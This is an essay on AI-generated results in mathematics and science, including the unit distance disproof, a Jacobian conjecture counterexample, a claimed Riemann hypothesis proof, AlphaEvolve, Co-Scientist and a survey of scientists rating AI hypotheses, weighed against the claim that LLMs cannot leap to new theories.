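| The Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions | July | Claude Fable | counterexample |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | November | Claude, with Levent Alpöge | proof |
| Minimum spanning trees take linear time | November | GPT-6.2 Astra | proof, by a new algorithm |
| Some operators have no invariant subspace | December | internal Claude model | counterexample |

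### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős studied how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid, most points have four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. Erdős got more pairs by rescaling the grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a grid point has 16 others at distance √65, so making √65 the new unit gives about 8n pairs. Some other numbers give even more pairs, but they need larger grids, and the total grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and The Decoder reports that he offered $500 for a disproof.

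OpenAI (2026) announced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture on 20 May. It shows that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians (2026) published a shorter version of the proof, with their comments, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. In their worked example, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n needs about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the factor n^ε reaches 2.

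According to Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the argument, and the technical paper has no human authors. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the writing with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

The new idea is to change the number system behind the grid. Grid points can stand for complex numbers a + bi with whole a and b. Unit distances then come from fractions of length 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5. This equals (2 + i)/(2 − i), where 2 + i and 2 − i are the factors of the prime 5. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes, whereas the model's proof fixes the primes and uses larger and larger number systems. In a system with f times as many dimensions, a suitable prime splits into f pairs of factors instead of one, which gives many more ways to form such fractions. The proof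 bounds both the number of points and the number of unit distances by fth powers of fixed numbers. The f therefore cancels in the exponent, log(unit distances)/log(points), and the right choices keep the exponent above 1 as f grows.

Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people had missed this. The natural generalisation takes one larger number system and adds primes to it, but the calculation gives Erdős's original bound for every such system, so nothing suggests that larger systems help. In Zahavy's terms, the OpenAI model found the construction without a gradient, since partial steps towards it would not have improved the bound. He lists reliance on a gradient among the limits of AlphaEvolve.

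Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample himself, using number systems of bounded size. He thought of using systems of growing size, but found them hard to think through and expected them to fail. The model's recorded reasoning raises a similar difficulty, that the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, but treats it as a possible source of counterexamples and "not just an annoyance".

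The nine disagree about how original this was. Arul Shankar concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that if someone had assembled the same experts to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent on the model's proof. She adds that no one had any particular reason to do so, and that published successes leave out the many false proofs AI has produced.

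Bloom also says that the result reveals less about geometry than a proof of the conjecture would have. Sendhil Mullainathan has proposed judging AI theories by their simplicity and explanatory reach as well as their accuracy, and this standard leads to a similar assessment. The construction settles the question and shows that deep number theory matters in plane geometry, but it gives no general account of distances between points.

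### How long a hint would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, proposes a way to measure how much insight a proof takes. Imagine giving an expert the shortest set of hints that would let them reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

The first term is included because an expert without the hints could try all 2ᵏ possible hints. A ten-bit hint replaces about a thousand guesses, and a forty-bit hint about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, the first hint is "look for a counterexample", which is only one bit but is surprising because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. A later hint is to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers suspects that the whole sequence of hints is short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 proof on the related distinct distances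 problem would need a much longer one.

He first misheard the news as a proof and thought mathematicians might soon be finished, so he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation.

The measure fits Zahavy's argument awkwardly. "Treat uniform acceleration and a uniform gravitational field as the same thing" is a short hint, so a system might find it by making enough guesses. But someone would have to follow up each guess to see whether it led anywhere, so the work required is closer to 2ᵏ × t. A mathematician can often discard a bad guess in an afternoon, but Einstein needed eight years to turn his guess into a theory, and no proof checker could have confirmed in 1907 that he was on the right track.

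### A counterexample to check by hand

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns maps that take a point (x, y, z) to three numbers, each given by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume around a point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible locally: no two points close together land on the same spot. The conjecture says the map is then reversible as a whole.

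On 20 July 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media, in a message that opened, as the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* records, with no capital letters. The map has these three components:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking these three values takes a few minutes of arithmetic.

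The formula looks improbable because all 1,329 possible non-constant terms of the determinant vanish, although three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao says he thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. He then explains why it works, using no tools more advanced than polynomial multiplication.

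1. Multiply a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic one, Q = cs² + dst + et². The result is a cubic whose coefficients are polynomials in a, b, c, d and e.
2. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as L. So three different pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic, and multiplication is not reversible as a whole.
3. Doubling L and halving Q also leaves the product unchanged. To remove this freedom, require a²e − abd + b²c = 1. The left-hand side is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, so the condition also keeps their roots apart. A small change in the cubic moves each root only slightly, which leaves no doubt about which root belongs to L. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally.
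4. The pairs now form a four-dimensional set. To get down to three dimensions, keep only those whose cubic has coefficient 1 in front of s²t, which means ad + bc = 1.
5. The remaining pairs have to form ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise. Put a = x, b = 1 + xy and c = 1 − (3/2)xy − ½x²z. The two conditions then give d = (1 − bc)/x and e = (1 + b − 2b²c)/x², and both divisions come out exactly, so d and e are polynomials too. We can also go back. For instance, y = 2bd − ae.

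The other coefficients of the cubic are be, ae + bd and ac. F₁ is be, F₂ is 2(ae + bd) and F₃ is 2ac. Step 3 implies that the determinant is never zero, and a polynomial in complex variables that is never zero must be constant. Near the origin F is approximately (z, y, 2x), so the constant is −2.

The three points that collide are the three ways of splitting one cubic, s²t − ¼t³ = t(s − ½t)(s + ½t):

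| L | Q | Point (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| t | s² − ¼t² | (0, 0, −1/4) |
| s − ½t | st + ½t² | (1, −3/2, 13/2) |
| −s − ½t | −st + ½t² | (−1, 3/2, 13/2) |

Tao finds that step 5, the surprising one, works for one type of three-dimensional slice but fails for the other two. He has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for this. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with the work leading to the map. The geometric explanation came afterwards and shows why the map works, not how Fable found it. We therefore can't tell from it whether Fable was thinking in terms of factoring cubics or reached the formula some other way. If Fable was thinking in those terms, its idea used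 only 19th-century algebra, but nobody had applied it to the problem in 87 years.

### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the price of each possible link. The cheapest network that joins them all is a minimum spanning tree. Fast methods for finding one have existed since the 1920s. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan gave a method whose average running time is proportional to the number of links, m, but it relies on random choices. The best proven time without randomness, which Bernard Chazelle established in 2000, was m multiplied by a function that grows without limit but never exceeds 4 for any network that could exist in practice.

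Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson reported on his blog in November. The three verified, simplified and clarified what GPT-6.2 Astra had produced. Of the five results, this one has the least practical effect and perhaps the clearest division of labour between people and AI.

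The new algorithm may also settle how fast an older one runs. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a deterministic algorithm and proved that, among algorithms that use prices only by comparing them, no other could beat it by more than a constant factor. Nobody could work out how fast theirs was. If the new algorithm is of the same type, it proves that theirs also runs in linear time.

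### The Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026 Jarred Sumner, a software engineer, set an unreleased version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it proved something else about the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. This was Claude's first result near the hypothesis, and Anthropic calls it an unintended by-product of the request. The paper, credited to Claude (2026), applies linear algebra to a formula connecting the zeros with the primes. According to its note on credit, Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and the argument is Claude's. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

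A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed three months later. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives the usual statement, that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The hypothesis can also be stated in terms of primes. Let ψ(X) be the sum of log p over all prime powers pᵏ up to X. This sum is close to X, and the hypothesis is that the difference is never much larger than √X.

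Alpöge explained in a note, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the proof descends from one Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a simpler problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system with q elements. Stepanov constructed a polynomial of degree D that has a zero of multiplicity m at every solution. Since a polynomial has at most D zeros, counting repeats, there are at most D/m solutions. Taking m to be about √q gives the bound that the corresponding Riemann hypothesis requires.

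Derivatives detect repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious derivatives. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem, and he guided the work to the setting that resembled that version. This led to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate one repetition of a zero. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million, and Alpöge expects that line alone to astonish his colleagues. He says there were tens of such steps, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

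So a person chose the analogy, and an AI supplied much of what made it work. This gives Zahavy some support, because the analogy is the most likely candidate for a jump. However, one of the two starting ideas was new, and Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov determinants, so an AI may also have supplied part of the starting point.

The proof's form makes its originality hard to judge. Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, and said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the first reactions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Aaronson expected it to take years to distil the ideas. A 76,000-line version followed within a week, so distilling them may take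 less time than he expected. By 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians were crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre for Jack Thorne's talk on the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the event to Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go and which commentators took for a mistake until AlphaGo won. The comparison fits the √X lifts well, and it also fits Zahavy's argument, because AlphaGo never changed the rules of Go.

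### The invariant subspace problem

Every square matrix of complex numbers has an eigenvector, a direction that it stretches or shrinks but does not turn. The line in that direction is an invariant subspace, because the matrix maps it into itself. In infinitely many dimensions, an operator may have no eigenvectors. One example is the shift, which moves every entry of an infinite list one place to the right and puts a zero in front. But the shift maps every list that begins with zero to a list that begins with zero, so those lists form an invariant subspace. Does every bounded operator on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional space with ordinary lengths and angles, have an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space?

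On 2 December Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, presenting an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the release credits an internal research model, and that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof, ran it through three independent checkers and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert space.

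That last point matters because Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed such operators decades earlier on more general spaces, where lengths need not come from angles, so a counterexample was a known type of answer. Mathematicians were still divided about Hilbert space, and in 2023 Enflo posted an argument for the opposite conclusion. The solution is five pages long and resembles what Daniel Litt, another of the nine commentators on the unit distance proof, describes as the rare cases in which a short, clever argument settles a well-known problem. In May, he suspected that many more were about to turn up.

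### Five theorems and no new axioms

All five results are theorems of existing mathematics. Go Check Yourself traced the nearly 56,000 definitions and statements on which the invariant subspace proof depends and found only the three axioms that most Lean mathematics uses. A defender of Zahavy can therefore say that AI has done more of what he granted it could do, which is deduction and search inside a fixed framework. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, written before the Riemann proof, argues roughly this. It counts choosing a direction and recognizing unexpected connections as forms of creativity, but finds that AI had not yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem.

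The defence applies equally to human mathematics. Wiles's proof adds no axioms, and neither does Galois's theory, since anyone can define a group within set theory. If staying inside the axioms makes a result deduction, then nearly all the mathematics of the last century was deduction, which leaves little room for the universal jump that Zahavy says mathematics requires.

Describing the AI's work as "search" doesn't explain much either. A five-page paper has perhaps 15,000 characters, and with 50 symbols to choose from, there are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length. A system that finds a correct one must have something to guide it, and when a mathematician has that, we call it an idea. Maynard and Shankar use the word "idea" when discussing the AI results.

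Zahavy seems to have drawn the line between deduction and invention in the wrong place. LLMs have supplied ideas that experts did not have, without a gradient, on problems where most opinion was wrong. But people had already stated all five problems, some of them generations ago, and everyone knew what a solution would look like. Einstein's first step in 1907 was to decide that the equal fall of all bodies needed explaining. Claude's August theorem comes closest to this among the 2026 results because nobody had asked for it, though Sumner had directed the model to the zeta function.

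### Concepts and conjectures from machines

Mathematicians took up conjectures from computers before LLMs existed. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti produced conjectures about networks, and mathematicians including Erdős wrote papers on them. One was that the average distance between two points of a connected network is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links among them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988.

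Definitions are harder to find. In the 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR defined refactorable numbers, which are whole numbers divisible by the number of their divisors. Nine, for example, has three divisors and is divisible by three. It turned out that two mathematicians had already defined these numbers in 1990, and the concept has remained a curiosity.

A 2021 collaboration between DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford came closer to a useful concept. A neural network learned to predict one property of knots, the signature, from geometric measurements, which showed that the two were connected. The mathematicians then formed the concept themselves. They identified the measurements that mattered to the prediction, combined them into a quantity they called the natural slope, and proved a theorem relating it to the signature.

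Gowers guesses that AI will soon also be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions, which he treats as separate from solving problems. The chains of theta lifts could be an early test of this. If number theorists extract a general notion from them and use it on problems unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, the proof will have contributed a concept, though credit may again be hard to divide. Groups took decades to become a standard tool, so a concept from November 2026 could not have become central to a field by December.

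### Does science need a community that invents language?

These results would not change the sociologist Harry Collins's position in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers can make discoveries, including ones people could never make, in what he calls a closed space, where the data are clean or the rules fixed. He includes mathematical problems in this category, along with chess and protein folding. His example of a false discovery is BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws. It was given data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to establish what counted as data.

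Collins argues that this second kind of work requires membership of a group. In his view, intelligence resides in communities, as English does in a society of English speakers, and individuals absorb it from those around them. LLMs imitate membership remarkably well because they learn from what communities have written. But when scientists face something unforeseen, they have to invent language for it together, and a system outside the group cannot take part.

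This objection differs from Zahavy's and is in some ways better, since it doesn't depend on bodily sensation and it explains why AI would solve problems with fixed terms first. It also fits the unit distance result, where the model drew on work by several schools of number theorists. Wood complained that the model's paper did not properly cite them.

But mathematics is less closed than Collins supposes. Although the axioms are fixed, the choice of definitions for a problem is open, and the unit distance model had to choose objects that hardly anyone in plane geometry used. New terms also tend to start with one or two people. Peter Scholze introduced perfectoid spaces in his doctoral thesis, and other mathematicians then took them up because they were useful. A machine could likewise propose a term and leave mathematicians to decide whether to keep it.

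The systems are also no longer plainly outside the group. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a human attempt at the same theorem. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours. Collins could answer that taking part in criticism is not the same as being socialised, and that the models learn nothing lasting from most conversations. But the lack of lasting learning reflects how companies currently deploy LLMs, and companies could change this by training models on the work the models do with mathematicians.

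## AI discoveries in biology, physics and engineering

In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm a model's idea once the model has written a full proof. Engineers can sometimes test candidate designs in a similar way, with a program that scores them. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program for improving algorithms, depends on such scores. Zahavy names it in his conclusion along with one other discovery system, the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana built to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. He ranks both among the most advanced of their kind but denies that either can jump to a new scientific theory.

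### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop modelled on natural selection.

1. A person supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a scoring function, which runs any candidate program and returns one or more numbers.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and asks an LLM to suggest changes.
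3. It applies the changes, runs the new program and scores it.
4. It stores the new program with its score. High scorers are more likely to become parents of later programs, but the database also keeps some that differ from the leaders, so that the search doesn't settle too early.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger ones, and the percentage reduction grows with each round. Matrices with 1,024 rows require five rounds, which takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method (48⁵ instead of 49⁵). Some older methods for 4 × 4 matrices use fewer than 49 multiplications, but they don't work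 when the entries are matrices.

### A score, not a gradient

Zahavy excludes AlphaEvolve because it "relies on a gradient", whereas Einstein had no error signal to follow. This use of "gradient" is loose. Computing a gradient requires an error that varies smoothly with a system's adjustable numbers. The text of a program doesn't vary smoothly, so AlphaEvolve computes no gradient over programs. Its LLM suggests a change, and the new program's score shows whether the change helped. Some of the programs it evolves do use gradients, including the starting program in the matrix work.

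AlphaEvolve needs a score that separates slightly better programs from slightly worse ones. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues scored each program on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from random starting points. A program that reached 49 more reliably therefore counted as progress, even before any program reached 48.

Zahavy's contrast mostly holds if we replace "gradient" with "score". In 1907, Newton's theory would have scored nearly full marks for agreement with the planets' orbits. But a score can also measure qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity, which Novikov and colleagues allow an LLM to grade. Someone could score theories of gravity on whether they fit special relativity and how many coincidences they leave unexplained, and AlphaEvolve could then search without any anomaly in the data.

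Such a score would probably have rewarded Nordström's theory as much as Einstein's. Anyone who decided to penalise a theory for not explaining why inertial and gravitational mass are equal would already have taken Einstein's first step. A better reason to deny that AlphaEvolve jumps is that a person decides what counts as an improvement.

That decision can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions.

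*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) reports a result in which the human and AI contributions can be measured separately. The work needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and nobody knows the smallest possible ω. The researchers reformulated the problem behind the best known bound and wrote a new gradient-based optimiser for it. The optimiser could adjust 7 million numbers, up from 25,000, and it lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the optimiser, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162 and the bound to 2.371177. People therefore contributed about 60% of the gain. All of the gain came from the laser method, which has been behind every improvement in the bound for 40 years.

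AlphaEvolve has meanwhile become a commercial product. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, note in an update that it became generally available in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists what it had done by May:

- It improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%.
- It raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.
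- It suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs, for simulating molecules on Google's Willow processor.

These are useful results, and in each case someone had already chosen the number to improve.

### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist has more freedom because it proposes its own hypotheses. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes the first version as working in four stages. Given a research problem and some working code, the system suggests ideas, writes and runs experiments, analyses the results, and writes a paper. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), it then reviews its own paper and stores the idea with the review so later ideas can build on them.

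Sakana put the cost of its AI Scientist at about $15 a paper. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) found that 42% of the experiments failed because of coding errors, and that the system wrongly labeled established techniques as new ideas. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a second version, which uses a tree search to try several variants of an experiment and extend the most promising. Sakana submitted three of this version's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and the reviewers accepted one, which reported that a proposed training method did not help. *AutoSOTA* (2026) criticizes systems like this for concentrating on ideas and manuscripts and often lacking the sustained experimental work needed to beat strong existing methods.

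Zahavy objects that the AI Scientist recombines existing concepts and has no sensory grounding. The point about grounding doesn't fit the system's field, machine learning. The AI Scientist can train, alter and measure neural networks directly, so it has better access to its subject than a physicist has to gravity. If a lack of grounding were the obstacle, the system should have produced new principles in this field. The more likely reasons it has produced none so far are the quality of the models it used and a process that starts from someone else's code and is designed to produce a paper that reviewers will accept.

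### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's Co-Scientist, introduced in February 2025, comes closer to proposing explanations. Its LLM agents suggest biomedical hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament.

Co-Scientist's most striking result came from a test by José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London. They study short stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells, and they wanted to know how identical stretches end up in very different species when each virus the DNA depends on can infect only a few. After years of work, they had found that the DNA builds its own shell and attaches tails from various viruses, and that the tail determines which species the particle can enter. They had not yet published this finding when they put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, with the group's own explanation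 ranked first.

So Penadés chose the question, and the experiments that confirmed the answer were already complete. Much of the answer was also in the material Co-Scientist received. New Scientist reported in 2025 that this material included a 2023 paper by the same group, which described the DNA taking tails from viruses. The group then thought the DNA could use only tails from viruses in the same cell. Penadés said that all the pieces had been published, but separately.

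Co-Scientist's contribution was to combine the pieces without the mistaken restriction. Einstein similarly had to drop the assumption that space is flat, but the failure of an earlier theory gave him a reason to. Co-Scientist may have left out the restriction by luck, without judging it false. The result changed how biologists think this DNA spreads but did not overturn a general principle.

Google also asked Co-Scientist for drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. Researchers selected some of its suggestions to test, and several inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. These results are better evidence of foresight because the tests came after the predictions. But the drugs and their targets were already known, so this was selective abduction. According to The Decoder, Zahavy thinks LLMs can do that.

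### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to recognise and cut the DNA of viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, as CNN (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times (2026) in *Did Anthropic's AI really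 make a scientific discovery on its own?*

That reply addresses a leak through the transcripts, but not Mestre's own explanation. Two groups searching similar databases could also find the same enzymes independently. A complete record of the instructions and the agents' work would help show who had the idea, much as a dated training set would for a model limited to what was known in 1907.

The dispute matters more for the question of credit than for Zahavy's argument. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. Biologists now have an unusual group of genes to explain, and explaining it would take a tested account of its function. The discovery hasn't changed any accepted principle.

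### A formula for gluons

In February 2026, OpenAI's models contributed to a theoretical physics result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists describe a collision by its amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of an outcome. Each gluon spins either with its direction of motion (+) or against it (−). According to the textbooks, the simplest approximation to the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon is −. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual proof fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way.

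The physicists calculated these exceptional amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, and the expressions quickly became unmanageable. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A second OpenAI model then produced a proof in about 12 hours. The team confirmed that the formula satisfies the known equations for such amplitudes.

The physicists had chosen the question and found the exception, but neither the literature nor the prompt contained the general formula. In Zahavy's terms, guessing the formula from the first few cases was induction and proving it was deduction. In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor guessed the formula for exactly two − gluons in much the same way, and other physicists proved it two years later.

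The result corrects a textbook statement but leaves the theory of the strong force unchanged. No collider can test it directly because the special alignment requires momenta that are complex numbers or a spacetime with two dimensions of time.

Celik and Al-Hashimi mention another result on the border of physics, a 166-page AI-generated manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluids always have smooth solutions. Either answer would be a theorem about 19th-century equations, not a new law of fluids. Mathematicians were still examining the manuscript when hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts appeared.

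### What 6,749 scientists thought of AI's ideas

Individual successes don't show how good AI's hypotheses usually are. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected much broader evidence in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, a survey published in June. They used 121,640 preprints from after 2023, about two-thirds in biology and the rest in medicine, social science and chemistry. An LLM extracted each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. The researchers discarded any puzzle or background that gave the hypotheses away, then had 26 models propose hypotheses of their own.

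Each author who took part received five AI hypotheses about their own paper. They rated each hypothesis on its novelty, its feasibility, how likely it was to be true and how willing they were to adopt it. A total of 6,749 scientists supplied 25,139 sets of ratings, roughly one scientist for every 18 papers. Those who replied did not differ measurably from those who didn't in age, output, citations or previous use of AI.

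Models that answered without first reasoning step by step produced very similar ideas, while reasoning models covered a wider range. In the detailed results, people rarely proposed null hypotheses, which are claims that there is no effect, relationship or difference, and every model proposed them even less often. The abstract makes the stronger claim that no model spontaneously proposes them. Bao and colleagues attribute the models' results to their training text, since journals seldom publish null results and scientists seldom write up failed experiments.

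This finding is relevant to Einstein's work because two of the principles he relied on are claims of no difference. Under the equivalence principle, no experiment inside the elevator can distinguish gravity from acceleration. Under the principle of relativity, no experiment can detect uniform motion. A model that habitually proposes effects would be unlikely to suggest either principle. But the survey left out arXiv, where physicists post most of their preprints, so it doesn't show whether the habit extends to physics. A user can also ask a model for null hypotheses.

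The models came out between late 2023 and 2025 and are old by now. They include GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 and o3, but no version of Claude or GPT-5. Only five were reasoning models, and two more were research agents. Reasoning widened the range of ideas, so current systems would probably do better on that measure. It is harder to guess whether they would propose more null hypotheses, because even the agents that could search the web rarely proposed them.

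The scientists who rated the hypotheses were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, although they considered those ideas less novel. A hypothesis's probability of being true influenced them about two and a half times as much as its novelty. By these standards, the equivalence principle would have done badly in 1907, when it seemed improbable and nobody could yet test its implications for light.

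LLMs were poor substitutes for these judges. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 is perfect. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks that rely on AI reviewers, such as *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*. Bao and colleagues then trained a model on the scientists' ratings. Given two biology ideas, it picked the one a scientist considered more novel in 69% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

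A learned judge of this kind could give AlphaEvolve a score for problems where no one can write a scoring function in code, but it would also reproduce the preference for familiar ideas. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn scientists' current taste much more easily than it can learn how that taste changes.

### Letting a person make the jump

*LLMs Can't Jump and They Shouldn't Have To* accepts Zahavy's view that LLMs can't make the leap to a new theory. It proposes that a model find contradictions in the literature, a person suggest an explanation, and a model work out and check the consequences. The essay points out that Einstein's work at the patent office exposed him to inventions for synchronising distant clocks, the central problem of his 1905 paper. It argues that LLMs can give scientists similar exposure to useful ideas by connecting fields whose researchers don't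 read each other's work.

The Penadés case supports the point about connecting scattered findings. It fits the division of labour less well, because the model proposed the explanation and people had done the testing. Celik and Al-Hashimi reject the opposite division, in which AI discovers and people justify the results, because they think every step requires human judgement.

In the essay, the model is also supposed to deliver "a well-posed puzzle". But the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate contradicted nothing in the physics of 1907, so a model looking for contradictions would have missed it. If the person has to notice such things unaided, the model saves time on everything except the hardest part. The essay's claim that "the jump was never the bottleneck" is plausible for most research, where people lose years to reading and calculation, but not for general relativity.

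The essay's precedent is chess, where teams of people and engines once beat engines alone, though it concedes that engines have since caught up. The division of labour in science may be just as temporary, and the essay gives no way to tell when it has ended. It also recommends giving capable, smaller models to many researchers. If those models resemble one another as much as the simpler ones in Bao and colleagues' survey did, many researchers will start from the same few puzzles.

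Physicists who leave the calculations to AI could also miss clues to new principles. Einstein changed his principles between 1912 and 1915 largely because his own calculations kept failing, and the details of each failure helped him see what to change. A physicist who receives only the finished derivation gets the answer sooner but may never see such details. Nobody has yet tested whether people who delegate this work become better or worse at finding new principles.
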